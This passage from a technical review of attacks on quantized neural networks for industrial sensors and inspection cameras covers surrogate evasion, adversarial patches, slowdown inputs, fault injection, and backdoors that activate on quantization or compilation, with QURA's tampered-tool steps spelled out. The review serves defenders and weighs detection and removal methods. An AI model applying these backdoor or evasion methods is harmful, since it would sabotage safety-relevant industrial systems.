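
The attacker in this experiment also had an unusual advantage, because the 50,000 queries were the target's own training pictures. For the pump's network, the equivalent would be the supplier's recordings of healthy and failing bearings. An outsider would have to use public recordings from laboratory rigs, which might produce a worse surrogate.

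The original full-precision model would probably be more useful to an attacker than any surrogate. Costa and Pinto's Carlini-Wagner attack, which had access to that model, reduced the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 5.6% while changing each pixel by at most about a third as much as Huckelberry and colleagues allowed. The attacks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives suppliers a reason to guard the full-precision file as carefully as the chip that runs the deployed model.

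### Is the attack specific to quantized hardware?

Huckelberry and colleagues say that the attack exploits weaknesses unique to quantized models, but their own figures count against this. PGD through a surrogate model lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 47.3 points at 8 bits and 44.6 points at full precision. For FGSM, the drops were 35.3 and 33.7 points. On person detection, PGD did slightly more damage at full precision (12.1 points) than at 8 bits (10.4). With 1,000 test pictures, each accuracy has a standard error of 1 to 1.5 points, so differences this small could easily be chance. They also report that the attacked CIFAR-10 pictures transfer equally well to the 8-bit and full-precision models.

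The surrogate attack is a good choice against 8-bit devices because it avoids the gradient masking that hampers ZOO and Square, but it is not specific to those devices. The argument for specificity relies on the ranking of attacks on CIFAR-10, where the surrogate attack beats ZOO and both Square attacks at 8 bits but loses to ZOO and the per-pixel Square attack at full precision. That ranking changes because ZOO and the per-pixel Square attack are much weaker at 8 bits, while the surrogate attack performs about the same. The per-pixel Square attack lowers accuracy by 82.2 points at full precision and by 5.2 at 8 bits, and ZOO lowers it by 63.6 points at full precision and not at all at 8 bits. The ranking also does not hold for person detection, where one of the Square attacks did more damage than the surrogate attack even at 8 bits.

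The comparison is also uneven because the surrogate attack could change each pixel by 0.03, while Costa and Pinto's per-pixel Square attack could change it by about 0.01. Huckelberry and colleagues took the figures for the rival attacks from Costa and Pinto.

The access that the experiment assumes is a greater concern for a plant operator. An attacker who can send digital signals over the wire between a sensor and a chip can already supply false readings. At the pump, they could replay an hour of vibration from a healthy bearing without a surrogate, gradients or any knowledge of the model. Evasion becomes worthwhile when the attacker can influence what the sensor measures but cannot reach the wire. For instance, a supplier of faulty castings might control the surface of a part that the customer's camera later inspects. *Breaking TinyML* mentions stickers and printed clothing as examples of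 such attacks, but its experiments used only injected images.

An attacker could build the surrogate outside the plant by querying an identical sensor bought for the purpose. The pump's network returns four class labels a second, so 50,000 queries would take about three and a half hours.

### Patches that survive rounding

A patch attack puts a pattern on a small part of the picture. Because the pattern doesn't have to be subtle, an attacker could print it and stick it on an object, which makes patches more relevant to visual inspection than faint changes to every pixel. Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks*, made patches on full-precision models and tested them on lower-precision versions. The table shows the attack success rate of LAVAN, one of the methods they used. ImageNet contains larger and more varied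 photographs than CIFAR-10.

| Network | Pictures | 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 87.2% | 83.7% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 89.0% | 85.6% | 79.8% | 77.2% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 89.1% | 60.1% | 55.3% | 50.7% |
| Swin-S | ImageNet | 91.8% | 62.1% | – | – |

The CIFAR-10 patches covered 6 × 6 pixels, or 3.5% of the picture, and 8-bit quantization barely weakened them. On ImageNet, the same quantization lowered the attack's success rate by almost 30 percentage points. Guesmi and colleagues describe both results as a failure of quantization to stop patches. A patch that works six times in ten is still dangerous, but the ImageNet models clearly gained some protection. The protection also depends on the patch method. A follow-up paper, *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique, 2025),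 reports that the success rate of another method, GAP, fell from 95.8% to 41.8% on one 8-bit CIFAR-10 network.

Adversarial patches remain effective when they are shifted or rotated. On the 8-bit version of ResNet-56, a patch's success rate fell from 83.2% to 80.8% when the researchers shifted it by 18 pixels in both directions, and to 80.7% when they rotated it by 30 degrees. Patches can also fool networks other than the one they were made on. A patch made on a full-precision ResNet-20 fooled an 8-bit VGG-19 in 74.5% of cases, so the attacker does not need to know which network the plant uses.

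The simplest explanation is that a patch can change a pixel far more than rounding does. A patch can turn a black pixel white, a change of 255 grey levels, while rounding the picture to 8 bits moves a pixel by at most half a level. Guesmi and colleagues also argue that the gradients used to create patches keep their direction better after quantization. However, the similarity they measured at 8 bits was only 0.28, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, so gradient direction probably explains little.

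All these patches were digital. On a production line, the pattern would have to survive printing, glare, dirt and motion blur from the conveyor before any rounding took place.

### Nearly complete transfer on a Jetson

Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, tested two networks that recognize imagined movements from electrical signals in the brain. The data have nothing to do with industry, but they are recordings over time from several sensors, which brings them closer to vibration readings than photographs are. The researchers pruned and quantized the networks, attacked every version with PGD and measured how well attacks prepared on one version worked on another. Their measure is

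transfer efficiency = (accuracy without attack − accuracy under transferred attack) / (accuracy without attack − accuracy under direct attack)

A transfer efficiency of 1 means that a transferred attack lowers accuracy as much as a direct one. For the first network, EEGNet, quantized after training, the efficiency from full precision to 8 bits was (57.42 − 22.78)/(57.42 − 22.57) = 0.994. In the opposite direction it was 0.997. These values call for some caution because, with four classes, an accuracy near 23% is already below chance, and efficiency tends towards 1 when both attacks push accuracy as low as it will go. The second network, ShallowConvNet, provides better evidence because PGD reduced its accuracy only from about 58% to 42%, and the transfer efficiencies were still 0.979 and 0.996.

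Pruning half the weights weakened the transfer of attacks a little more, with efficiencies of 0.963 and 0.928 for EEGNet and about 0.90 in both directions for ShallowConvNet. Pruning did not help against direct attacks, which left the pruned EEGNet at 23.6% accuracy and the full-precision version at 22.8%. With 70% of the weights removed, accuracy fell to 26% without any attack, so an attack could lower it very little.

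Most of this work used 8-bit arithmetic simulated on larger computers. To check the simulation, Rehman and Shafique ran one trained set of quantized models on a Jetson Orin Nano. The predictions matched those from the simulation in 95% to 98% of cases, with and without attack. The Jetson ran some of the steps in 32-bit arithmetic, so the check is weaker evidence for microcontrollers that use only integer arithmetic.

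An earlier experiment at Bosch found a similar result when models moved to a different chip. In *Enhancing TinyML Security*, Shah, Govindarajulu and colleagues (2024) prepared attacks on a PC and replayed them on two small devices. On a Raspberry Pi, FGSM changed the class of 67.9% of handwritten digits, the same share as on the PC, although it needed changes about ten times the usual limit. On an ESP32 microcontroller with a gesture recognizer, the strongest attack succeeded in 95.8% of cases, also the same as on the PC. Shah and colleagues don't say whether they rounded the models to 8 bits. One file took up 84 kB for about 38,000 weights, or more than two bytes each, whereas an 8-bit weight takes one byte. The experiment therefore shows that moving a model to a smaller chip doesn't protect it by itself, but it doesn't establish the effect of rounding.

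### Why the results differ

Costa and Pinto found that many attacks transferred poorly, while Rehman and Shafique found that attacks still did almost all of their damage. Four differences between the experiments probably explain most of this disagreement.

Rehman and Shafique used PGD throughout, which uses all of the permitted perturbation to push an input as far into the wrong class as it can. Several of Costa and Pinto's attacks stop at the decision boundary. When they used attacks that push further, such as AutoAttack, transfer to 8-bit models was nearly complete, as it was for Rehman and Shafique.

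The attacks also differ in how they get their gradient. Rehman and Shafique simulated the rounding in a way that preserved a usable gradient, so gradient masking did not occur. ZOO and Square used only the output of the 8-bit model. Costa and Pinto cite earlier work in which masking appeared when the intermediate values were rounded, but not when only the weights were.

The effect of a small change also depends on the type of input. CIFAR-10 images are stored in whole grey levels, so rounding removes any change smaller than half a level. Brain-signal readings, however, can fall anywhere between two steps. If the 8-bit input covers values from −4 to 4, one step is about 0.03, and a change of 0.005 moves roughly one reading in six to the next step. Across the 24,750 readings in each recording, the average change is still what the attacker intended, and a network that adds up many readings responds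 to it. The frequency strengths given to the pump's network also fall between steps, so its model should behave more like the brain-signal networks than the photograph classifiers.

The quantization method can change the result. In one experiment by Guesmi and colleagues (2025), a full-precision model had 3.2% accuracy under PGD with a limit of 0.03, compared with 8.3% for a version quantized after training and 52.6% for a version trained with simulated rounding. Rehman and Shafique found no such gap between the two methods. The 52.6% may reflect real robustness or a masked gradient, and determining which would require an attack transferred from another model.

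Costa and Pinto report an oddly low similarity of 0.00 between the gradients of the full-precision and quantized CIFAR-10 models, while Rehman and Shafique report 0.998 for EEGNet. Yet in Costa and Pinto's experiments, PGD images did equal damage to the full-precision and 16-bit CIFAR-10 models at every attack strength. Equal damage would be surprising if the gradients were unrelated, so the zero may come from how they measured similarity.

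A supplier who tests the 8-bit model only with attacks prepared on that model will overestimate its robustness. Under the per-pixel Square attack on CIFAR-10, the model's accuracy is 82.3% when the attack is prepared on the 8-bit model but 29.9% when it is prepared on the full-precision model, so the lower figure is the one to report.

### Inputs that slow a model down

Some networks have several exits and save time by stopping at the first one whose prediction is confident enough. A slowdown attack changes the input so that no early exit reaches that confidence and the device has to run the whole network. DeepSloth, an attack from 2021, does this with the same kind of small changes that evasion attacks use. The final answer may still be correct, in which case checking the predicted classes for errors would not reveal the attack.

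Suppose a PLC with a 10 ms cycle runs a network of four blocks that take 3 ms each, and ordinary inputs exit after the first block. If an attacker forces every input through all four blocks, the model's running time rises from 3 ms to 12 ms, which exceeds the cycle by 2 ms even without the rest of the control program. If the rest of the cycle needs 4 ms, the model has only 6 ms, so more than doubling its usual running time causes an overrun. A long enough overrun trips the watchdog and puts the PLC into fault mode, so the attacker can stop the machine without causing any misclassifications.

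For a model outside the cycle, the attack only delays the result. The pump's network has 250 milliseconds to produce each result, so a delay of a few milliseconds makes no difference.

Engineers can avoid the problem by using a network without early exits, which performs the same calculations for every input. Otherwise they have to plan for the slowest case. In the example, 12 ms does not fit in the cycle, so they would need a smaller network, a longer cycle or a rule that stops the model after the second block at 6 ms. The rule keeps the model within the deadline but reduces accuracy on difficult inputs, and an attacker can still force the model to answer from its second exit.

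Timing tests also have to use the deployed model. Rounding changes the confidence at each exit, so some inputs that left early before conversion may continue afterwards. Conversion can also have unexpected effects on the speed of networks without exits. On the Jetson, the 8-bit version of EEGNet took 2.09 times as long as the full-precision version, because the device kept part of the calculation in 32 bits and spent time converting between formats. ShallowConvNet became 26% faster. A slowdown like EEGNet's would increase a running time of 3 ms to more than 6 ms without any attack.

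### Defences and what they cost

A device can send only the final class and keep the probabilities inside the chip. This defence needs no extra memory or time and blocks attacks such as ZOO and Square, which need the probabilities. It did not stop the attack by Huckelberry and colleagues, which used a surrogate model trained only on final classes.

Adversarial training adds attacked inputs with their correct labels to the training data. It needs more computing during training but no extra computing on the device, which suits microcontrollers. Costa and Pinto trained their models this way at full precision, using PGD, and then quantized them. On the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 9.8% to 73.2%, but under the Carlini-Wagner attack it rose only from 5.6% to 18.0%. Under GeoDA, accuracy was 13% with or without the defence, although the attack needed a total change about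 two and a half times as large against the defended model.

The defense lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs from 87.5% to 81.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 91.0% to 78.5% on person detection, while the coffee model lost only one percentage point. The person detector made more than twice as many mistakes with no attacker present. A plant would face these extra mistakes every day, even if no attack ever came. Guesmi and colleagues' 2025 results suggest that the order of steps also matters. Their adversarially trained model was right on 78.3% of ordinary inputs at full precision, 71.8% when they simulated rounding during training and 65.3% when they quantized it afterwards.

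Costa and Pinto found that defences that worked at full precision also worked after quantization, but those that worked after quantization did not always work at full precision. With defensive distillation, which softens the teacher network's probabilities, the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model kept 80% accuracy against the Square attack with a limit on total change to the input, while the full-precision model fell to 50%. Much of the apparent benefit at 8 bits may therefore come from gradient masking, which an attack built on a surrogate model would bypass.

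Training against patches also adds no work on the device. Guesmi and colleagues (2024) trained a network on patches of different sizes, positions and bit widths. This reduced the attack success rate on the 8-bit version from 57.5% to 10.7%, while ordinary adversarial training reduced it to 39.7%. The 57.5% figure is puzzling, because elsewhere in the paper smaller patches succeeded 83.7% of the time on an 8-bit network of the same design.

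Their 2025 version varies the bit width during training and adds noise to the gradients. At 8 bits on CIFAR-10, patches unlike those in the training data succeeded 26.7% of the time, compared with 73.7% for an older method of patch training. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 87.8% to 84.3%, a loss of 3.5 points, although the paper reports a loss of less than 2. In one of its tables, patches become less successful against the defended CIFAR-10 model as the number of bits falls, but in another they become more successful. The large improvement over the older method looks credible, but the exact success rate is uncertain.

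Input filtering is meant to clean the input before it reaches the model. Feature squeezing reduces the number of colours in a picture and smooths it, then compares the model's outputs for the original and simplified versions. A large difference suggests an attack. The comparison requires running the model twice, so a 3 ms inference becomes at least 6 ms. Pixel Defend uses a second neural network to rebuild the picture. That network grows with the size of the picture, and Costa and Pinto could test it only on the small CIFAR-10 images.

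They report that both filters removed small changes very well and became less effective as the changes grew. Filters are easier to run on microcontrollers with a floating-point unit or a signal processor, which the cheapest chips lack. The tests used attacks prepared against unprotected models, so an attacker who knows about the filter might do better. Smoothing vibration data could also remove the short, sharp shocks that indicate a damaged bearing.

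## Experiments with models that turn malicious when converted

An attacker can tamper with the model instead of its input, planting a backdoor that becomes active only after conversion. The customer tests the full-precision model, perhaps scans it for backdoors, and finds nothing wrong. When the customer then quantizes the model with an ordinary tool, the rounding activates the backdoor. This works because a harmless full-precision model can round to the same deployed model as a malicious one.

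In most of these experiments, the model supplier is the attacker and the conversion tools have not been tampered with. In one, the supplier is honest but somebody has tampered with the tool. A study of compilers also looked for problems in models when there was no attacker. Plant operators need to distinguish these cases because a check that detects a tampered tool can miss a malicious supplier.

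### Training a model to change when rounded

Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021), in *Qu-ANTI-zation*, trained image classifiers to behave differently before and after rounding. Training adjusts the weights to make a number called the loss as small as possible, and their loss was

loss = E(f(x), y) + λ [α E(f(x′), y) + β E(q(x′), t)]

E measures the error, f is the full-precision model and q is the same model after rounding. x is an ordinary picture, y is its correct class, x′ is the same picture with the trigger added, and t is the class the attacker wants. The part before the bracket keeps the full-precision model accurate. Inside the bracket, the α part trains the full-precision model to ignore the trigger, and the β part trains the rounded model to output t whenever the trigger appears. The numbers λ, α and β set how much each part counts.

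The attacker needs the rounded model's error during training, and quantization-aware training already simulates the rounding. Hong and colleagues also summed the bracketed term over several bit widths so that one model would work against customers who choose different precisions. Their trigger was a white square in the corner of the image, measuring 4 × 4 pixels on CIFAR-10. The table shows the attack success rate. Tiny ImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

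| Network | Pictures | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 29.3% | 30.8% | 96.2% |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 11.3% | 99.2% | 100% |
| MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-10 | 9.2% | 96.6% | 99.9% |
| VGG16 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.4% | 99.4% | 100% |
| ResNet18 | Tiny ImageNet | 22.1% | 94.2% | 98.8% |
| MobileNetV2 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.4% | 96.8% | 97.1% |

Before conversion, two of the three CIFAR-10 backdoors succeeded about as often as chance, which made them practically invisible. The VGG16 backdoor was partly active at full precision, and conversion to 8 bits hardly changed it. The attack is therefore less reliable at 8 bits than at 4, although it worked in five of six cases at 8 bits.

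Quantization changes ordinary backdoors much less. When Hong and colleagues planted a standard backdoor in 40 networks and quantized them, its success rate changed by about 10 percentage points on average, so a jump from 11% to 99% takes deliberate training.

The same method can reduce accuracy without any trigger. One ResNet18 classified 93.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at full precision but 10.0% at 8 bits, a drop that anyone who tried the converted model would notice. In a more selective version, conversion to 8 bits reduced accuracy on a single class from 98.9% to 0.0%, while accuracy on the other nine classes stayed at about 92%.

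An attacker does not need to supply the whole model. Hong and colleagues simulated federated learning, in which many participants train one model together without sharing their data, and let the attacker control 5 of 100 participants. Over 350 rounds of malicious updates, the backdoor's success rate in the quantized model rose from 20% to 81%.

### Activation by a standard converter

Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, showed that the attack works through unmodified versions of TensorFlow Lite and PyTorch Mobile, tools that developers use. They changed only the model. For TensorFlow Lite, they focused on full integer conversion with 8-bit weights, the format that suits microcontrollers.

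Optimizing everything at once was unstable, so the researchers split the work into two steps. They first trained an ordinary backdoor that was active both at full precision and after rounding. Then they retrained the model to remove the backdoor at full precision, using projected gradient descent (applied to the weights, not to an image) to keep it effective in the rounded version. This is possible because an attacker can change a weight without affecting the rounded model, as long as the weight still rounds to the same integer.

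Three networks, each trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, showed no backdoor at full precision, but after conversion to 8 bits the attack succeeded close to 100% of the time. Four detectors found no backdoor in the full-precision models, and two of them, ABS and MNTD, also missed the active backdoor in the converted models.

Ma and colleagues reported the attack to Google's TensorFlow Lite team, who confirmed that adjusting the tool would not prevent it. The weakness comes from post-training quantization in general. A plant therefore cannot rely on a future patch or an up-to-date converter to protect it from a supplier who has prepared a model to turn malicious when converted.

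### Activation by a compiler

A backdoor can also appear without any reduction in precision. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) kept the weights in 32-bit floating point and relied on compilers merging operations and reordering additions, which slightly changes floating-point sums. For models without a backdoor, the original and compiled versions always predicted the same class on 100 test pictures per model, and their outputs differed by less than a millionth. The attack makes that difference change the predicted class.

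The attacker splits the network at an early activation layer and designs a trigger that produces larger values there than ordinary pictures do. Next, the attacker looks for a threshold that the triggered values exceed only in the compiled version. Suppose a triggered picture gives 5.0000000 before compilation and 5.0000005 afterwards, while ordinary pictures stay below 5. The attacker subtracts 5 before a ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero. For the triggered picture, the original model then passes on zero and the compiled model passes on a very small positive number. Finally, the attacker retrains the rest of the network so that this difference decides the class.

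Chen, Peng and colleagues tried this on six image networks, using three compilers (PyTorch's own, TVM and ONNX Runtime), a server processor and a graphics card. Before compilation, the trigger did no better than chance, and four detectors scored the models much like clean ones. After compilation, the attack success rate was between 96.6% and 100%. The abstract gives 100%, which is fair for five of the networks, but the sixth's rate was below 97% in four of its six settings. On ordinary pictures, the compiled models agreed with the originals at least 99.9% of the time, so comparing the two on normal data would reveal nothing.

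An attacker can also target one combination of compiler and hardware. Chen, Peng and colleagues prepared a model for PyTorch's compiler on the graphics card. The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time in that setting and about 10.8% of the time, which is chance level, in the five others. Plant staff who compiled this model for an office computer and tested it there would find no sign of the attack, even if they knew the trigger.

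The attack depends on floating-point arithmetic, so in this form it does not threaten the pump's 8-bit integer network. Industrial PCs and embedded graphics processors more closely resemble the experimental setup. Another test used TensorRT, Nvidia's compiler for its graphics chips, and the attack on a small network succeeded every time.

### A tampered conversion tool

*Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes QURA, an attack in which the full-precision model is clean but the attacker has altered the quantization tool. The attacker might publish a package under a name that resembles a real one, run a conversion service, or be an employee with access to the code. QURA changes only whether each weight rounds up or down.

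The altered tool needs the model and the calibration data, which the customer hands over anyway. It works as follows:

1. It searches for a small patch that pushes the full-precision model towards the attacker's class, and adds this patch to copies of the calibration pictures.
2. For every weight in a layer, it calculates which rounding direction would strengthen the backdoor and which would preserve accuracy.
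3. Where the two directions agree, it fixes the weight. It also fixes a small share of the weights on which they disagree, choosing those that help the backdoor most and harm accuracy least. This share was 3% for images at 4 bits and 20% at 8 bits.
4. It rounds the remaining weights so as to keep the layer's output on clean pictures close to the original, and then moves on to the next layer.
5. In the last layer, it also optimizes the rounding directly for the attacker's class.

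For CIFAR-10, 512 unlabelled pictures were enough. The table shows the attack success rates at both precisions and the accuracy at 8 bits with an untampered and a tampered tool. ViT is a vision transformer, a newer type of network. Even the small version used here has several million weights.

| Network | Pictures | Success, 4 bits | Success, 8 bits | Accuracy, honest 8 bits | Accuracy, tampered 8 bits |
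|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 87.8% | 35.1% | 92.1% | 88.9% |
| ResNet-18 | Tiny ImageNet | 78.5% | 95.3% | 53.4% | 20.5% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 99.9% | 61.3% | 91.1% | 90.5% |
| VGG-16 | Tiny ImageNet | 89.9% | 98.5% | 50.7% | 41.1% |
| ViT | CIFAR-10 | 99.99% | 99.2% | 97.5% | 97.2% |
| ViT | Tiny ImageNet | 99.96% | 98.1% | 73.7% | 74.7% |

The attack is effective and hard to notice at 4 bits, but the 8-bit results for ResNet and VGG in the table are either unreliable or conspicuous. A customer would surely question a model whose accuracy fell from 53% to 20% during conversion. The best 8-bit result on these two networks was VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, where the attack succeeded 83.6% of the time and reduced accuracy by only 0.4 points.

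The difference between 4 and 8 bits is consistent with the size of the steps. If the largest weight is 1, one step is 1/127 at 8 bits and 1/7 at 4 bits, so rounding up instead of down moves a weight about 18 times as far at 4 bits. Eight-bit devices thus have some protection against QURA, although the transformer results show that it isn't general. Developers who use 4 or 2 bits to fit a model on a very small chip lose that protection.

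Part of the attack's success comes from the patch itself. With ViT on Tiny ImageNet, the optimized patch already sent 30.9% of pictures to the attacker's class before any conversion, much like the adversarial patches of the previous section. In the other cases the figure was 13% or less, and mostly below 3%, so most of the success there came from the rounding. Optimizing the patch still mattered. On ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 at 4 bits, a patch of the same size that the tool had not optimized succeeded only 3.3% of the time.

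### Differences that nobody planted

Chen, Peng and colleagues also compiled the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, without modifying them first. They adjusted each of 100 photographs until a model's two highest scores were almost equal, then checked whether the compiled model chose a different class from the original model. If it did, they replaced the least important pixels with random values for as long as at least 80% of the resulting pictures still changed class. They call the remaining pixels a natural trigger, and found such triggers in 31 of the 100 models.

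"Backdoor" is a strong word for this because the triggers are large. In one published example, the researchers could randomize 25,373 pixels, which leaves about half the picture as the trigger if it had the usual 224 × 224 pixels. The pictures were also built to lie exactly between two classes, where any small disturbance would change the result, so an attacker could not use such a trigger to make the model assign an arbitrary picture to a chosen class. A camera on a production line is unlikely to encounter such a trigger by accident. However, the result does show that when an original and a compiled model agree on test data, this does not prove that they agree on all inputs, even if everyone involved is honest.

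### Five detectors before and after quantization

In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) tested whether existing backdoor detectors still work on quantized models. They planted an ordinary backdoor, active at full precision, in two ResNet-18 networks, one for CIFAR-10 and one for traffic signs. The trigger was a white 3 × 3-pixel square. They then ran five detectors on each network at three precisions.

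Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that turns any picture into a given class and flags the model if one class needs an unusually small patch. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures look for two distinct groups among the network's intermediate values. STRIP blends a picture with others and checks whether the predicted class changes unusually little. Fine-Pruning looks for units that are idle on clean pictures.

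At full precision, 2 of 10 experiments detected a backdoor, both using Neural Cleanse. At 8 bits, none of the 10 did, although the backdoors still succeeded more than 99% of the time. At a simulated 4 bits, Neural Cleanse found the backdoor only in the traffic-sign network.

Pandey and Ye conclude that 8-bit quantization neutralizes all the detectors they tested, but four of the five had found nothing at full precision, so quantization could not make them worse. The only evidence for the conclusion is that one detector failed on two networks after quantization. If two detections were distributed at random among the 20 experiments, both would be at full precision about one time in four. The experiments were also not independent, because they all used the same two trained networks.

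The result may also have a more ordinary explanation. For CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse found a patch of size 215.6 for the attacker's class at full precision, compared with a median of 282.1. At 8 bits, it returned 27.9 for every class. Identical values suggest that the search received no usable gradient from the quantized network and shrank all the patches alike. PyTorch's dynamic quantization, which Pandey and Ye used, normally converts fully connected layers and leaves convolutions alone, so it probably changed only the last layer of these networks. That would explain why accuracy and attack success changed by less than 0.1 points. If so, the test is better evidence of how a gradient-based detector performs on an integer layer than of how 8-bit models behave in general.

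Other results also support the view that an attacker who prepares for a particular detector is probably a bigger problem than the rounding. Chen, Zhang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on nine models that QURA had attacked, and it flagged seven. They then tried two strategies for generating the attack's trigger in a way that avoids this detector, and it flagged none of the nine models under either.

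Pandey and Ye advise practitioners to run detectors before quantization. That makes sense for ordinary backdoors, but those of Hong and Ma are still dormant at that stage, so practitioners also need to scan the deployed model. For gradient-based detectors, this requires simulating the integer arithmetic in a way that still provides gradients. Ma and colleagues built such a simulation for their attack, which cut the time for one round of training from more than 83 hours to about 2 minutes. A defender could build one for detection.

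### Removing the backdoor

A dormant backdoor depends on exactly how the weights round during conversion, so a defender can try to disrupt it by changing the weights slightly beforehand. Ma and colleagues recommend adding random noise to the full-precision weights. Hong and colleagues had already tested noise as large as the rounding error against their own attack, and the backdoor still succeeded about 99% of the time.

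*Quantization as a Malicious Task* (Yang, Tsai and Yu, 2026), a later comparison, helps to explain the disagreement. In its tests, noise reduced the success of Hong's attack on ResNet-18 from 98.2% to 25.6% at 8 bits but had practically no effect at 4 bits. The right amount of noise also varied between networks. With noise of standard deviation 0.01, a different attack at 8 bits still succeeded 43% of the time on one network, while another network's accuracy fell from 49.7% to 1.3%. Yang and colleagues tried several noise levels and reported the one that best balanced high accuracy with low attack success. A plant that doesn't know the trigger can measure accuracy but not attack success.

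Their own method, QVec, replaces random noise with a calculated correction. It borrows from task arithmetic, the practice of adding or subtracting the difference between two sets of weights to give a model an ability or take one away. The defender quantizes the model once, notes how far each weight moved, shifts the original weights in the opposite direction and quantizes again:

W′ = W − α (Q(W) − W)

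W is the original weight, Q(W) its rounded value and α the strength of the correction. In the earlier example, a unit with 100 weights of 0.4 steps each lost its alarm because every weight rounded to 0. With α = 0.5, each weight moves from 0.4 to 0.6 and rounds to 1. The sum becomes 100 instead of 0, so the alarm works again, although the correct sum is 40. At this strength, the correction reverses the rounding of every weight more than a third of a step from the nearest integer, which is about a third of all weights if they are evenly spread. The overshoot suggests why the method tends to reduce accuracy somewhat.

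On ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 at 8 bits, QVec reduced the success rate of Hong's attack from 98.2% to 0.14%, while accuracy fell from 90.2% to 88.8%. On MobileNetV2 at 4 bits, 9% to 18% of attacks still succeeded against QVec. With EFRAP and LAC, two older defences that change the rounding procedure, under 2% of Hong's attacks on that network succeeded, and accuracy was higher than with QVec. On Tiny ImageNet, QVec did much better than both against the other attack.

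Yang and colleagues say that QVec needs no trigger samples, but its algorithm tries several values of α and, among those that keep enough accuracy, picks the one with the lowest attack success rate. Measuring that rate requires the trigger, so a defender without it can check only accuracy and has to guess which of the remaining values to use. When no value keeps enough accuracy, as happened once on Tiny ImageNet, the procedure falls back to α = 0 and deploys the original model with its backdoor. Yang and colleagues also assume trustworthy tools and fixed rounding rules, so the method offers no protection against QURA.

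Retraining is the more thorough remedy. Hong and colleagues removed their backdoor by briefly retraining all layers on part of the original data. Retraining was less effective against the compiler attack, whose success rate on one CIFAR-10 network fell from 100% to 24.4%, compared with about 10% for a clean model. Retraining requires labelled data, computing power and the full-precision file, and a plant that buys a finished sensor usually has none of these.

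### Checking the conversion

Testing the deployed model on the device catches every attack that lowers ordinary accuracy, including the one that ruins accuracy on a single class, provided the test contains enough examples of each class. It does not catch a backdoor if none of the test pictures contains the trigger, however many there are, because the model behaves normally without it.

A tampered tool leaves different evidence. Ordinary rounding moves a weight by at most half a step, unless the weight lies outside the permitted range, but a tool that controls the rounding direction can move it almost a full step. If a weight of 38.1 steps appears in the deployed model as 39, it was not rounded to the nearest step. Chen, Zhang and colleagues suggest this kind of comparison for anyone who has kept the full-precision model. It is not conclusive, because some legitimate tools also round weights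 away from the nearest step to preserve accuracy, and QURA was developed from one such method. The engineer therefore has to know which rounding rule the tool is supposed to follow, and repeat any merging of layers that came before the rounding.

Reproducible conversion avoids the need to judge individual weights. The supplier and the plant each convert the same full-precision file on separate computers, using the same tool version, settings and calibration data, and compare the results byte by byte. If the results differ, one of the tools or one of its inputs is wrong. This works only if the tool gives the same output every time. The check fails if both parties downloaded the same malicious package. It also cannot detect a backdoor planted by a dishonest model supplier, because an honest conversion activates the backdoor and both parties would obtain the same malicious model.

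### An inspection model from an integrator

Suppose a foundry wants a camera to find cracked castings. An integrator downloads a public network, retrains its last layer on photographs from the foundry and delivers a full-precision file with a good test report. The foundry's engineer converts the file to 8 bits and installs it. If the network's publisher planted a backdoor that stays dormant until conversion, a casting with a small mark on it might now pass inspection even if it is cracked. The integrator may have known nothing about the backdoor.

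Researchers have tested the conversion step of this scenario most thoroughly. In tests on public datasets of photographs, digits and traffic signs, standard tools activated such backdoors when converting models to 8 bits. The experiments described here did not include OpenVINO, the toolkit that Siemens' camera module relies on, so it remains unknown how OpenVINO rounds a model prepared for this attack.

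One relevant experiment has tested retraining the last layer. Hong and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on Tiny ImageNet and retrained only its last layer for CIFAR-10. The new network put 70% of the pictures with the trigger into a single class, but not the class the attacker had trained for. The backdoor therefore survived, but the attacker no longer controlled its effect. At the foundry, where the only classes are "cracked" and "sound", the mark might just as easily make the camera reject good castings as accept cracked ones. A dishonest integrator who knows the foundry's classes would still be able to control the effect.

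The trigger is the least convincing part of the evidence. In the image experiments, the researchers inserted a digital pattern into the picture file. A mark on a real casting would face the same obstacles as a printed adversarial patch. The networks were also larger than any that run on a microcontroller. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, which suits an embedded graphics processor or an accelerator module but is over 40 times the size of the pump's network. It is unclear whether a network of 250,000 weights can hide a dormant backdoor and still do its job.

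The version without a trigger may be more practical for sabotage, and an ordinary test report can hide it. If the foundry tests the converted model on 1,000 castings, 10 of them cracked, a model that misses every crack can still score 99% for accuracy. The engineer would find the fault by placing castings with known cracks in front of the installed camera and counting how many the model rejects.

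## Laboratory experiments with physical faults

An attacker with physical access can use fault injection to make a model fail, even if the model and conversion tools are uncompromised and the supplier has tested the model on the device. Compression changes the effect of a fault because quantization changes how much a bit flip can alter a weight, and pruning removes spare weights that might have compensated for the error.

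### How a fault gets into a chip

In an electromagnetic attack, the attacker holds a small coil close to the chip and sends a short burst of current through the coil. The changing magnetic field induces voltages in the chip's wiring, which can flip bits in memory or corrupt an instruction on its way to the processor. The field passes through the chip's package, so the attacker doesn't have to open the package. To cause a voltage glitch, the attacker must connect to the chip's supply line and briefly lower the voltage. Signals then settle too slowly, and the processor may store a wrong value or skip an instruction.

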